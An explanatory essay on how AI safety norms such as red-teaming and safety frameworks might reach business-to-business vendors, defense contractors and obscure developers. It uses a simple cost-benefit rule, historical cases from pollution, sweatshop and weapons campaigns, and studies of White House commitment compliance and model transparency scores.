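# How safety norms reach AI developers that public pressure does not move

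## Which AI developers public pressure does not reach

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies and laboratories that train AI models or build products on them. A safety norm is a practice that governments, customers or the public expect these developers to follow in order to reduce harm, whether or not a law requires it. Examples include testing a model before release and reporting incidents.

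Several norms began as promises. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed the following year. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the signatories agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The commitments carried no penalties and had no monitoring system. Another norm is the frontier safety policy, which explains how a developer will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had published one by 2025. *Evaluating AI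 Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that legislators have started to use these policies as a point of reference, so a promise can later become law.

Until that happens, a developer needs some other reason to comply. The most familiar is public pressure, in which critics expose poor conduct and customers, employees or investors react. This works only on a company with something to lose. A reputation-insensitive developer is one whose revenue, hiring and funding would change little if critics publicly attacked its safety conduct. A company whose managers care a great deal about safety can still fit this definition. Reputation-insensitivity is also a matter of degree, since a developer with loyal customers may still depend on researchers who would quit over a scandal.

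A channel is a route by which someone else's demand makes a developer adopt a safety norm. Public pressure is one channel, and others are government purchasing, business customers, suppliers, liability and insurance. Direct regulation is the baseline for judging each channel, because a legislature can impose a practice on every developer in its territory, famous or obscure. A channel is worth having where it works sooner than a law, costs less, or covers developers the law leaves out.

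Business-to-business vendors, defense contractors and low-profile developers are the companies most likely to be reputation-insensitive. These categories can overlap, and a real company may only partly fit the definition of reputation-insensitive.

### Business-to-business vendors

A business-to-business vendor sells AI to other organizations, not to the public. One example is Cohere, a Toronto company that trains its own language models. Cohere had 300 customers in October 2026, including the banks RBC and TD Bank, the telecoms company Bell Canada and the technology company Fujitsu, according to Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026). TipRanks (2026) put its staff at 1,019 in June. Schwarz Group, a large European retailer, leads Cohere's latest funding round. The chipmaker Nvidia is also a backer, and the Government of Canada has agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion.

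Members of the public who dislike Cohere's conduct have no subscription to cancel. They also can't see much of how its models are used. Customers can run the models in their own data centers, even on machines with no internet connection, as chief executive Aidan Gomez told Fortune (2026). In a fully private deployment, Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing environment, so Cohere and the press could both miss a failure there.

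Cohere does have demanding customers. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) writes that enterprises in fields such as finance and healthcare "expect and require" high standards of safety and security from their suppliers. The company lets customers run their own tests, and it has an outside firm try to break into significant new models before customers deploy them.

These demands, however, favor protection against risks to the buyer. Cohere gives priority to the risks that matter most to enterprises. Its illustrative ratings put the chance that a model produces discriminatory summaries of job applications as high, and the chance that someone uses a model to write malicious software as low, because employers usually control what staff may do with company tools. In the post announcing the framework, Cohere (2025) described itself as "not focused on speculative risks". A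 bank has more reason to pay for a model that will not leak its records or expose it to a discrimination suit than for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm others. A vendor that follows its buyers closely may therefore neglect the norms meant to prevent such a disaster.

Cohere is not wholly insulated from public opinion either. It signed the White House commitments, and one of its investors answers to voters. Selling to businesses also does not imply secrecy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's rating of how much developers disclose, found the business-to-business companies in its sample considerably more transparent than the rest, though Cohere was not in the sample.

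### Defense contractors

BigBear.ai, based in McLean, Virginia, sells AI to military and intelligence agencies, along with tools for checking identities and inspecting cargo. One of its products runs AI models on devices close to the fighting, where troops may have no link to a data center. Another, Ask Sage, gives government staff access to generative AI on systems that meet federal security standards.

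BigBear.ai depends heavily on the US government, which supplied $114.7 million of its $127.7 million revenue in 2025, or about 90%. Lower sales to the government accounted for $28.4 million of the $30.6 million fall in revenue from the year before. Different government offices hold different contracts, but according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator, customers that each supplied more than a tenth of revenue together provided 51% of it, and each of them can end its contracts at will. If one does, BigBear.ai can generally recover its costs and the profit on work already done, but nothing for the work it had expected to do.

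BigBear.ai's staff and funders add little exposure to public pressure. The vast majority of its 579 employees at the end of 2025 worked in the United States and held an active security clearance, and many worked in customers' secure facilities. They seem less likely than engineers at a consumer app company to leave because a newspaper attacks a military product, though this is an inference from the kind of work they chose. The company's funding comes from the stock market, where it raised $693 million in 2025 through share sales and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price).

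BigBear.ai warns its investors that problems with AI could bring "reputational harm or liability". This is weak evidence that public pressure affects the company, because the warning is one of more than thirty in a list that also covers natural disasters and stock exchange rules. The reputation that matters to the company is probably its reputation with government contracting officers.

Even a prominent contractor can be beyond the reach of public pressure. Anduril, which makes drones, radar systems and the software that connects them, had revenue of $2.25 billion in 2025, nearly 18 times BigBear.ai's. It raised $5 billion in May 2026 in a round led by the investment firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Journalists can easily find a company of that size, but their criticism will do it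 little harm so long as the armed forces keep buying and investors expect them to continue.

### Low-profile developers

A low-profile developer is one that journalists, campaigners and rating bodies rarely examine. Arcee AI of San Francisco was such a company at the start of 2026. It had 30 people, VentureBeat reported, and had raised just under $50 million in total. It then committed $20 million to a single training run, which produced Trinity, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Trinity has 400 billion parameters, so a very small team can now produce a very large model.

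*美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, describes Arcee as a little-known start-up. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, recalls that almost every leading venture capital firm turned the company down. The report attributes this to investors' limited interest in American open-weight companies and does not cite safety conduct as a reason.

Arcee's users are harder to describe than Cohere's customers because a business or a hobbyist can download Trinity and adapt it without negotiating a contract. Arcee doesn't have to know who is running the model or for what. The page for Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview*, an early version, showed 501 downloads in a month. A developer in this position may have no large customer able to make demands of it.

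These developers also receive little outside scrutiny. Stanford CRFM scored 13 companies in 2025, and Arcee, BigBear.ai and Cohere were not among them. Arcee is also not among the twelve developers that METR counted as having frontier safety policies. Magic is, although it is also a small company that few people outside the industry have heard of. Obscurity therefore does not prevent a developer from adopting a norm, but it does remove one of the reasons to adopt it.

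An obscure developer can become well known quickly. Investors valued Arcee at more than $1 billion by September 2026 (Dina, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, 2026), and a company worth that much attracts reporters. For an open-weight developer, the attention may come too late to do much good, because nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### When a developer adopts a practice

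If public criticism has little effect on any of these companies, the next thing to ask is who else could move them. A vendor has demanding customers and a contractor has one dominant customer, while an obscure developer may have neither. A simple decision rule puts the possible sources of pressure on one scale. Take a company that cares only about profit. It adopts a practice that costs *c* dollars a year if

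*c* < *R* + *S* + *D* + *I*

Here *R* is the reputational loss that the practice avoids, and *S* is the profit from buyers who require the practice and would otherwise leave. *D* is the expected liability avoided, meaning damages and legal costs multiplied by their probability. *I* is the saving on insurance premiums. All four are yearly amounts. The rule leaves out founders' convictions, which lead some of them to adopt expensive practices that no buyer or critic has asked for. It is most useful for companies whose founders would not do this.

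A practice that costs $2 million a year, such as outside testing of every major release, illustrates the first two terms. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a consumer firm earns a yearly profit of $500 million. Without the practice, it faces a 10% chance each year of an exposure that would cost it 5% of that profit, or $25 million. Its *R* is therefore 0.10 × $25 million = $2.5 million. This exceeds the practice's $2 million cost, so the firm adopts it on reputational grounds alone. If the chance of exposure fell below 8%, *R* would drop below $2 million and the firm would need another reason to adopt the practice.

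A business-to-business vendor makes a profit of $30 million a year. Few people watch it, and its customers care little about headlines, so it faces a 1% chance of losing 2% of its profit, or $600,000. Its *R* is therefore $6,000, and it does not adopt.

Even if exposure were certain, *R* would rise only to $600,000, less than a third of the cost, so more scrutiny alone would not be enough. Campaigners would also have to make each exposure more damaging to the vendor, which they can hardly do without persuading its customers.

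If one buyer supplies 20% of the vendor's profit and insists on the practice, $6 million is at stake, which is a thousand times the vendor's *R* and three times the cost of complying. The vendor adopts the practice if it believes the buyer. If it suspects a bluff, *S* shrinks to $6 million multiplied by the chance of losing the account, and adopting still pays as long as the vendor puts that chance above about one in three. A buyer that supplied only 7% of the profit would be enough if its threat to leave were certain.

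For a defense contractor, *S* can cover almost the whole business, which makes the government's demand stronger than any other. If the government dislikes a practice, *S* turns negative because adopting the practice puts the contracts at risk, and no plausible value of *R* would make up for them. For a low-profile developer with no large accounts, *R* and *S* may both be close to zero. That leaves liability and insurance, which depend on whether the company has assets worth suing for and whether it buys cover.

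The four terms can overlap, and counting the same loss twice overstates the pressure on a company. If a bank drops a vendor after a scandal because the vendor had skipped a test the bank required, the vendor's lost profit could go under *R* or *S*, but not both. Liability and insurance overlap in a similar way. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a practice cuts a company's expected damages by $1 million a year and that an insurer pays all such damages. The company saves money only if the insurer lowers its premium, so a premium cut of $1 million belongs under *I*, and *D* is zero.

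## How public shaming works, and what it achieved in other industries

In the decision rule, public pressure appears as *R*, the chance of an exposure multiplied by the profit it would cost. That one chance hides several separate events. Somebody outside the company has to observe the conduct, and somebody has to trace it to that company. An audience then has to hear about it and care, and the people who care need some means of making the company pay. Written out, this gives

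*R* = *o* × *t* × *j* × *L*

where *o* is the chance that an outsider observes the conduct in a given year, *t* is the chance that the outsider can trace it to the company, *j* is the chance that an audience then judges it badly enough to act, and *L* is the yearly profit that this audience can take away.

In the invented examples, the consumer firm's 10% chance of exposure could come from *o* = 0.5, *t* = 0.5 and *j* = 0.4, and the business-to-business vendor's 1% from *o* = 0.2, *t* = 0.25 and *j* = 0.2. Because the terms multiply, raising one achieves little while the others stay small. If a reporter were certain to observe the vendor's conduct, its *R* would rise from $6,000 to $30,000, still far below the practice's $2 million cost.

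For a business-to-business vendor, tracing is often the weak step. When a bank's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, the customer sees the bank's name and may never learn whose model produced the answer. The bank knows but has little reason to publicize the failure. Observation can also fail when the model runs in a private deployment.

Secrecy also hides much of what a defense contractor does. The US government publishes records of many of its contracts, so once the facts are out, tracing them to a contractor can be fairly easy. But shaming may still fail, because the people who object to a weapon are not its customers, and the ministry that buys it may not share their objections.

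Public shaming fails at the first step with a low-profile developer because nobody is watching it. If the developer releases open-weight models, tracing fails too, since another company can alter a model, rename it and build it into a product. Even a scandal that everyone correctly blamed on the developer might do it little harm if it has no large customers.

### Polluters who volunteered

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to promise to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The program was called 33/50 after its goals of cutting the national total by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, relative to 1988. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, companies could choose which of the chemicals to cut, and whether to cut releases to air, land or water. They were free to go back on their promises. The EPA said it would not go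 easier on participants when enforcing other rules, and it could offer them little besides public recognition.

Toxic pollution was a favorable setting for reputational pressure because a law already made emissions visible and traceable to the companies responsible. Since the late 1980s, large industrial plants have had to report their toxic releases every year, and the EPA publishes the figures for each plant in its Toxics Release Inventory. Anyone could look up a company's emissions, but some companies had more to fear than others from people who did.

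*Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (Arora and Cason, 1996) found that large firms with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to join. Participation was also higher in industries that have closer contact with final consumers and spend more on advertising per dollar of sales. The four steps predict this, since a maker of household goods, unlike a maker of industrial solvents, has shoppers to lose.

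Consumers were only part of the reason firms joined. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that chemical firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid future legal liability and the cost of complying with mandatory rules. Innes and Sam (2008), reviewing this research, listed green marketing, potential liability and company size as reasons for joining. A large polluter with no consumers could therefore still have a reason to volunteer, but that reason falls under *D*, the liability term of the decision rule, not *R*.

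Joining the program did not necessarily mean cutting emissions. National releases of the 17 chemicals fell by half ahead of schedule, but not all of that drop was due to the program. The count began in 1988, three years before the EPA sent its first invitations, so it included cuts that companies had made without being asked. Two of the chemicals were ozone-depleting solvents that companies had to phase out anyway under an international treaty.

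Researchers have to compare participants with similar non-participants to isolate the program's effect. Khanna and Damon did this for chemical firms, correcting for the fact that firms chose whether to join, and found that participants reduced their releases by more. A company could join but leave some of its plants out, so Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared individual plants belonging to companies that had joined, using data from 1991 to 1995. Releases fell over those years, but participation did not significantly reduce them further at the participating plants.

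These findings conflict less than they seem to. The EPA praised companies, and hardly anybody outside a company knew which of its plants were taking part, so a plant gained no reputation by participating. Comparing plants within a company misses any effect recognition had on the whole company, such as emissions cuts at every plant to protect its name. The plant-level result does show that enrollment alone achieved little where it brought no reward or penalty. The 33/50 studies give better evidence that exposure to consumers makes a company sign a pledge than that signing makes it pollute less.

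The chemical industry also ran its own program, Responsible Care. It grew out of the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Lenox (2004) recounts in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the American industry's trade association launched its version in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of chemical companies. Members promised to follow codes of practice for such things as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the program's first decade, the association had no outside inspectors to check compliance and no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

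*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants had reported to the EPA and adjusting for each plant's size, its industry and how toxic its chemicals were. Members improved more slowly than the other companies, though they should have improved faster if membership led companies to behave better.

Two mechanisms could produce this result, and the data do not show how much each contributed. Under adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide gain the most from a respectable label, so they are especially keen to join. Under free riding, members benefit from the industry's better reputation whether or not they do the work, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Both depend on a failure at the tracing step. The public distrusted "the chemical industry" and could not tell one company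 from another, so a member that ignored the codes looked the same as one that followed them.

Public pressure may still have moved the industry as a whole. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that chemical companies had been getting cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. An industry representative replied in the same article that Responsible Care had since replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program that third parties verified. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the early Responsible Care lacked some features of successful programs. Successful programs are backed by some form of coercion, either from campaigners or from a government threatening to regulate, and they often use outsiders to check compliance.

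Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, the White House commitments on AI had no penalties or monitoring. The program's early record is therefore a reason not to treat a developer's signature as evidence of its conduct.

### From a famous brand to its suppliers

Clothing and footwear are a more encouraging case, because public pressure there reached companies that the public had never heard of. In the 1990s activists campaigned against low pay and harsh conditions in factories in Indonesia and elsewhere that made goods for Western brands. American shoppers could not have boycotted factories whose names they did not know, but they knew Nike. In 1998 its chief executive conceded that people had come to associate Nike's products with slave wages and forced overtime. Nike could then press its suppliers to improve pay and conditions, because they depended on its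 orders.

Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism*, studied how anti-sweatshop campaigns affected wages in Indonesia. They compared wage growth before and after the campaigns began at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and sectors that activists targeted. They used other firms to control for wider changes in the economy. The campaigns led to large increases in real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) at the targeted firms.

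Indonesia was also raising its minimum wage sharply in the same period, so the campaigns account for only part of the rise in wages. In an earlier version of the research, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, Harrison and Scorse (2004) estimated that the minimum wage and the campaigns together raised real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants by 50%.

But the targeted firms also invested less and earned lower profits, and the smaller plants among them became more likely to close. Total employment did not fall significantly, because surviving plants took on workers as others shut. The 2004 paper concluded that activism had probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia, which would have put them beyond this campaign's reach.

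For AI, the Indonesian result means that public pressure can sometimes reach a developer that doesn't care about its reputation. If a well-known company builds its product on an obscure vendor's model, critics can shame the well-known company and leave it to press the vendor for changes. Environmental certification has spread along supply chains in a similar way. But the activists in Indonesia could find out which factories supplied which brand, and outsiders can check wages against a payroll. A company that buys an AI model would find it harder to tell whether the vendor had tested the model properly. Shaming brands also has no effect on suppliers that don't sell to them.

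### Companies that make weapons

Arms makers are a harder test of public shaming because their main customer is a government, which may want the product that campaigners want to stop.

In 1996 the campaign group Human Rights Watch began writing to American companies that had helped to make antipersonnel landmines. No single company made a mine from start to finish. The Pentagon usually gave a contract to one large firm, which bought parts from many others, and final assembly often took place in government-owned factories. Some suppliers made capacitors, resistors or diodes that could also be used in a pager or a refrigerator. Most of the work was therefore tracing who had supplied the parts. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) drew on a database of federal contracts, requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and invoices that had become public through a lawsuit against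 a Wisconsin mine maker called Accudyne. The invoices were detailed enough to show a delivery of 6,005 resistor networks for one type of mine in April 1990. *Exposing the Source* identified 47 companies, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged.

Human Rights Watch then wrote to each company about what it had found. In the letter, which appears in its *Appendix C*, it said that campaigners would publicize the companies' names and call on shareholders and other citizens to act. A company could avoid the "stigmatization" campaign by renouncing any future role in producing antipersonnel mines before the report came out. Seventeen companies did so, seventeen refused in writing, and thirteen sent no written answer.

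Motorola was the first of the companies to renounce antipersonnel mines. Footage from Cambodia had shown one of its chips inside a Chinese mine, and an internal audit then confirmed that its parts were in American mines too. In July 1996 it promised to do everything reasonable to avoid knowingly selling parts for these mines, and it sent its plants a forty-page manual on how to comply. Many of the other companies that renounced mines copied Motorola's wording almost exactly, including S&K Electronics, a small company on an Indian reservation in Montana that had very little public reputation to protect.

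Most of the companies that renounced mine work made general-purpose parts, and mines were a small part of their business. The companies that refused included those with the largest stake in mines. Alliant Techsystems had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, and its subsidiary Accudyne had won an estimated $150 million more. Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Thiokol also refused. There were exceptions on both sides. Hughes Aircraft renounced mine work although it had designed and built a complete mine system for the Army, while Vishay, which made standard electronic parts, protested that it could not control what customers did with them and hinted at legal action. Other parts makers had the same difficulty, and promised only that they would not knowingly sell parts for mines.

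Ownership seems to have mattered too. Going by the parent companies in Human Rights Watch's *Appendix B*, four of the six foreign-owned companies renounced (67%), compared with 13 of the 41 American-owned ones (32%). Six companies are too few to prove much, but one of them, the Utah explosives company Dyno Nobel, shows how foreign ownership could add pressure. Dyno Nobel at first kept open the possibility of supplying mine parts again. The Norwegian state held a majority of the shares in its Norwegian parent, and Norway had already banned production at home. When Norwegian reporters asked their government whether it would let an American subsidiary get round the ban, Dyno Nobel changed its position within days.

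The best evidence about defense contractors comes from their refusals. CAPCO of Colorado wrote that it would go on supporting the country's need for self-destructing mines "as deemed necessary by our Government". The president of Quantic Industries called the matter a political decision and wished the campaigners luck with public officials. AAI Corporation told Human Rights Watch that it did not make mine systems and did not intend to. When Human Rights Watch wrote back to congratulate it, AAI promptly asked to be left off the list of companies that had renounced mines. AAI gave no reason, but plausibly it worried more about how the Pentagon would see its presence on the list than about how the public would see its absence.

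Having a well-known consumer brand did not guarantee that a company would yield to pressure either. General Electric was then the world's largest company and sold appliances to millions of households. It had received $667,000 in federal mine contracts from 1989 to 1992, compared with annual sales of $79 billion, and said it had no active contracts for such work. A promise would have cost it almost nothing, but it declined to make one. One representative was concerned that critics might hold the company responsible for "historical" events. A company may prefer to say little if it expects a promise to draw attention to its past.

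The campaign asked very little of the companies. Human Rights Watch believed that no American factory had made an antipersonnel mine since November 1996, the Pentagon planned to buy none through 2004, and mine work did not appear to be a significant source of income for any of the companies. Only 17 of 47 agreed, even though *c* in the decision rule was close to zero. The pledges were not really tested in the years that followed, because the Pentagon ordered no new antipersonnel mines.

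The threat of publicity also seems to have achieved more than the publicity itself. The seventeen companies renounced involvement in mine production before the report appeared. By the end of 1997 the total had reached nineteen, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*. In April 2000 the group wrote again to 27 of the holdouts, and only Quantic had changed its mind. A company that cares about its reputation has the most reason to act while it can still stay off the list. The companies still on the list after publication were largely those that had already decided they could tolerate being named.

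Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, made a more consequential decision when it announced on August 30, 2016, that it would stop producing them. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many of the bombs fail to explode and go on killing people for years. More than 100 countries have joined a 2008 treaty that bans the weapons, but the United States has not.

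Textron gave a commercial explanation for its decision to stop making cluster bombs. Its filing with the US securities regulator cited "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting official approval for sales in the "current political environment" (Abramson and Jensen, 2016, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*). The United States had not budgeted money to buy the weapon for itself since 2007, so Textron depended on foreign buyers such as Saudi Arabia and India. Those sales needed approval from the executive branch and Congress.

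Wareham (2016), in *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, speaking for the Cluster Munition Coalition, instead credited the treaty, years of questions from activists and investment analysts, and researchers' evidence from Yemen. Saudi Arabia's coalition had used Textron's bombs in civilian areas there, and researchers found several cases in which the bombs did not meet the requirement that fewer than 1% fail. A local reporter near Textron's headquarters in Rhode Island covered the story, more than 3,000 people signed a petition, and police arrested three activists who had chained themselves to the company's front doors.

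The order of events suggests that both accounts are partly right. Investors and activists had questioned Textron for years while it kept making the bomb. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia because of the evidence from Yemen, and in June a House amendment to bar them failed by only 204 votes to 216. Textron gave up the bomb about three months after the suspension. The campaigners' research probably mattered, but mostly because it persuaded politicians to withhold approval for sales to Textron's customers. If so, the loss belongs under *S*, the profit that depends on buyers, and shame worked indirectly, through the officials who controlled the sales.

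Public shaming more plausibly had a direct effect on the contractor Northrop Grumman than on Textron. When Northrop Grumman distanced itself from cluster munitions in 2021, its chief executive reportedly spoke of being thoughtful about human rights. Human Rights Watch (2021) inferred that the company had come to value avoiding the label of cluster munition producer more than it valued the business. Human Rights Watch is a campaign group interpreting a company's motives, but nobody seems to have offered a rival explanation as strong as the lack of orders was in Textron's case.

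The supply continued after private companies withdrew. Elbit Systems, a privately owned Israeli contractor, gained a cluster shell called the M999 when it acquired another arms company in 2018. It canceled production after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the treaty. Meanwhile, Israel had set up a state-owned company, Tomer, with no such limit on what it made. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that the US Army adopted the M999 under a new name, the XM1208, and that in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year, $210 million contract with Tomer to produce it. The contract was worth more than Tomer's earlier sales for a whole year, which were $173 million.

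Investors could punish Elbit, but they had no leverage over Tomer, which is owned by one government that never joined the treaty and sells to another. Production in the United States may follow. In late 2025 the US Army asked for bids from contractors able to make at least 30,000 of the shells a year, with the aim of building domestic capacity, according to Responsible Statecraft's *New US cluster bombs pose 'severe, foreseeable dangers'*. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also rolled back restrictions on American use of antipersonnel mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

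The campaigns helped drive several private firms out of the business, and the United States went about a decade without a manufacturer. But they could not stop a determined customer from finding another supplier, and a large enough order can bring a new one into the market.

### Boycotts and government contracts

In Textron's case the pressure reached the company through politicians. In *Blacklisted Businesses* (2016), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Timothy Werner tested whether politicians and officials generally become less willing to be associated with a company after activists call a boycott of it. They found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's campaign contributions, Congress invited it to testify at fewer hearings, and it won fewer government contracts.

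A boycott can therefore hurt a company even if its customers ignore it. Politicians do not want voters to associate them with a disgraced firm, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed McDonnell about the research, they are particularly careful about this in an election year. For a company that depends on public contracts, losing politicians' support could cost more than a drop in retail sales. Campaigners might therefore be able to use a boycott to make a firm that sells to both consumers and the state lose money over its conduct.

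It is hard to be sure that a boycott itself causes a company to lose contracts, because activists tend to choose companies that have already done something objectionable, and officials might avoid those companies for the same reason. McDonnell and Werner also examined whether the damage depended on the media attention a boycott attracted, the political prominence of the issue and the status of the company. A small AI vendor would score low on all three. Few reporters would cover a boycott of a company their readers have not heard of, and few politicians would fear being linked to the company.

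BigBear.ai's dependence on the government could make it vulnerable to this kind of pressure, but only if officials found the association embarrassing. The company has no consumer product to boycott, so campaigners would have to persuade officials directly, as they did over Saudi Arabia. In February 2026, human rights groups, churches and others published an open letter urging the United States to cancel the Tomer contract. Mines Action Canada (2026) reported that Israel had resumed production under the contract by September.

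## What AI companies' records show about pressure and conduct

If fear of bad publicity makes AI developers adopt safety norms, companies with famous products should have better safety records than the vendors and contractors that the public ignores. Two studies allow a rough check, and their results conflict. In one, the best-known model developers could show more evidence than business vendors of keeping their promises to the White House. In the other, researchers rated how much companies disclose about their models, and business vendors took the top three places.

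### Promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored all 16 signatories separately and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They used only evidence available by the end of 2024.

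The average score was 53.3%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Most of the September group, including Cohere, IBM and Salesforce, sell mainly to other organizations.

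Two of the September signatories do a lot of defense work. Palantir sells data analysis software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies. Scale AI prepares training data for other developers and sells Donovan, a system for planning military operations. Palantir scored 46.7% in the study, and Scale AI scored 40.0%.

Even these scores are generous, since Palantir got half of its 14 points because commitments did not apply to it. Four were for the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, which its main products do not make. Three were for the commitment to protect model weights, because the researchers did not know of any frontier model that Palantir had developed. (The text of the study gives Palantir 36.7%, which is what it would score without those three points.) On the 23 indicators that did apply, Palantir earned seven points, or 30%.

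Six of the eight September signatories received the four labeling points by default, compared with two of the seven July signatories. Scoring each company only on the indicators that applied to it lowers the September average from 44.6% to 37.5% and the July average from 69.0% to 67.2%. The default points therefore make the gap between the groups look smaller.

Companies earned points on two indicators just by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, because its members share information about risks with one another. Excluding both indicators narrows the gap between members and other companies only from 33.7 percentage points to 30.5.

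Reputation could explain the gap, but so could the kind of work the companies do. The White House wrote the first version of the commitments for models more powerful than any then available, and the July signatories included the companies most likely to build them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for these companies' existing practices. A promise to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons makes more sense for OpenAI than for a company that builds business software on other developers' models.

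Apple is one of the world's best-known consumer brands, yet it scored lowest, with four points out of 30 (13.3%). This is evidence against the idea that fame produces compliance. Apple had less time than the others, since it signed in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Because it makes image-generating AI, it also did not get the labeling points by default, and it showed no evidence that it had carried out its plan to label AI images. But four more points would have raised its score only to 26.7%, still the lowest. One of the points it earned was for privacy, which is a large part of its marketing. A famous company may protect its reputation on the issues its customers care about and do little on the rest.

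The scores on individual indicators fit this idea. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps market them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every risk listed in the commitments, and only those two had formal agreements to share information with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Setting aside Palantir's default points, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points for protecting model weights. Customers cannot see that kind of work, and few would choose a chatbot because of it.

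But a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and the researchers did not use leaks or press reports. Salesforce said it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it got no red-teaming points because it gave too little detail. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the same public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

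This limit matters most for defense contractors. Palantir may well give the Pentagon test results under its contracts, but those contracts are not public. The researchers did not count information shared through them, so a contractor that tests thoroughly but keeps the results secret scores zero, the same as one that does not test.

Scale AI is more revealing, because testing is part of its business. It red-teams models for other developers, and it built a benchmark that measures whether a model has knowledge useful for making weapons of mass destruction. Yet the researchers found no published safety evaluation of Donovan, its own military product. Scale AI clearly knew how to test models, and other developers paid it to, but perhaps nobody was asking for public tests of Donovan.

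### Openness among business vendors

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It rated 13 developers on 100 indicators covering how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. It counted a developer as business-to-business if it let other companies connect their software to its model but offered no consumer app on Google's app store. Of the four such developers, IBM scored 95 out of 100, Writer (an American company that sells AI to large organizations) 72, AI21 Labs (an Israeli model developer) 66 and Amazon 39.

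These four averaged 68. Seven companies that served both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and two consumer-focused ones, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about 23. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored lowest, with 14 each. Moving Amazon out of the business group because it is a household name would widen the gap.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because a company that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks. The gap between business vendors and the other companies was largest for the data and computing power used to build a model, where the business vendors earned about five times as many points. For example, a bank has a reason to ask whether a model's training data was pirated, while few chatbot users would think to ask.

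But customer demand cannot be the whole explanation. AI21 Labs and Amazon already had business customers in 2023, when they scored 25 and 12, among the three lowest scores in the first edition of the index. A vendor can also answer a customer's questions privately. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies to fill in reports themselves. About half of the points that AI21 Labs and Writer earned that year came from information they had not published before. The index may have given little-known companies an easy way to look better than Google.

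Disclosure was easier for the business vendors partly because they had less to hide. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Google declined to publish how much computing power it had used, arguing that competitors could work out its methods from the figures. The most secretive developers also made the models that probably used the most computing power. In the decision rule, this would make *c*, the cost of the practice, lower for a small business vendor than for a frontier developer. A vendor might then disclose more even if nobody was pressing it harder.

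The way the researchers collected information also favored the business vendors. All four wrote their own reports, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers had to write reports for the other six companies from public sources, and those six averaged 25, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Among those seven, the business vendors averaged 68 and the other three 36, so self-reporting accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

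Companies that refused to take part are a bigger problem. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and only 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM. The researchers scored xAI and Anthropic anyway because they considered them too important to leave out. Cohere declined and got no score. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell to enterprises. So secretive business vendors could drop out of the sample instead of pulling down their group's average as secretive famous developers did.

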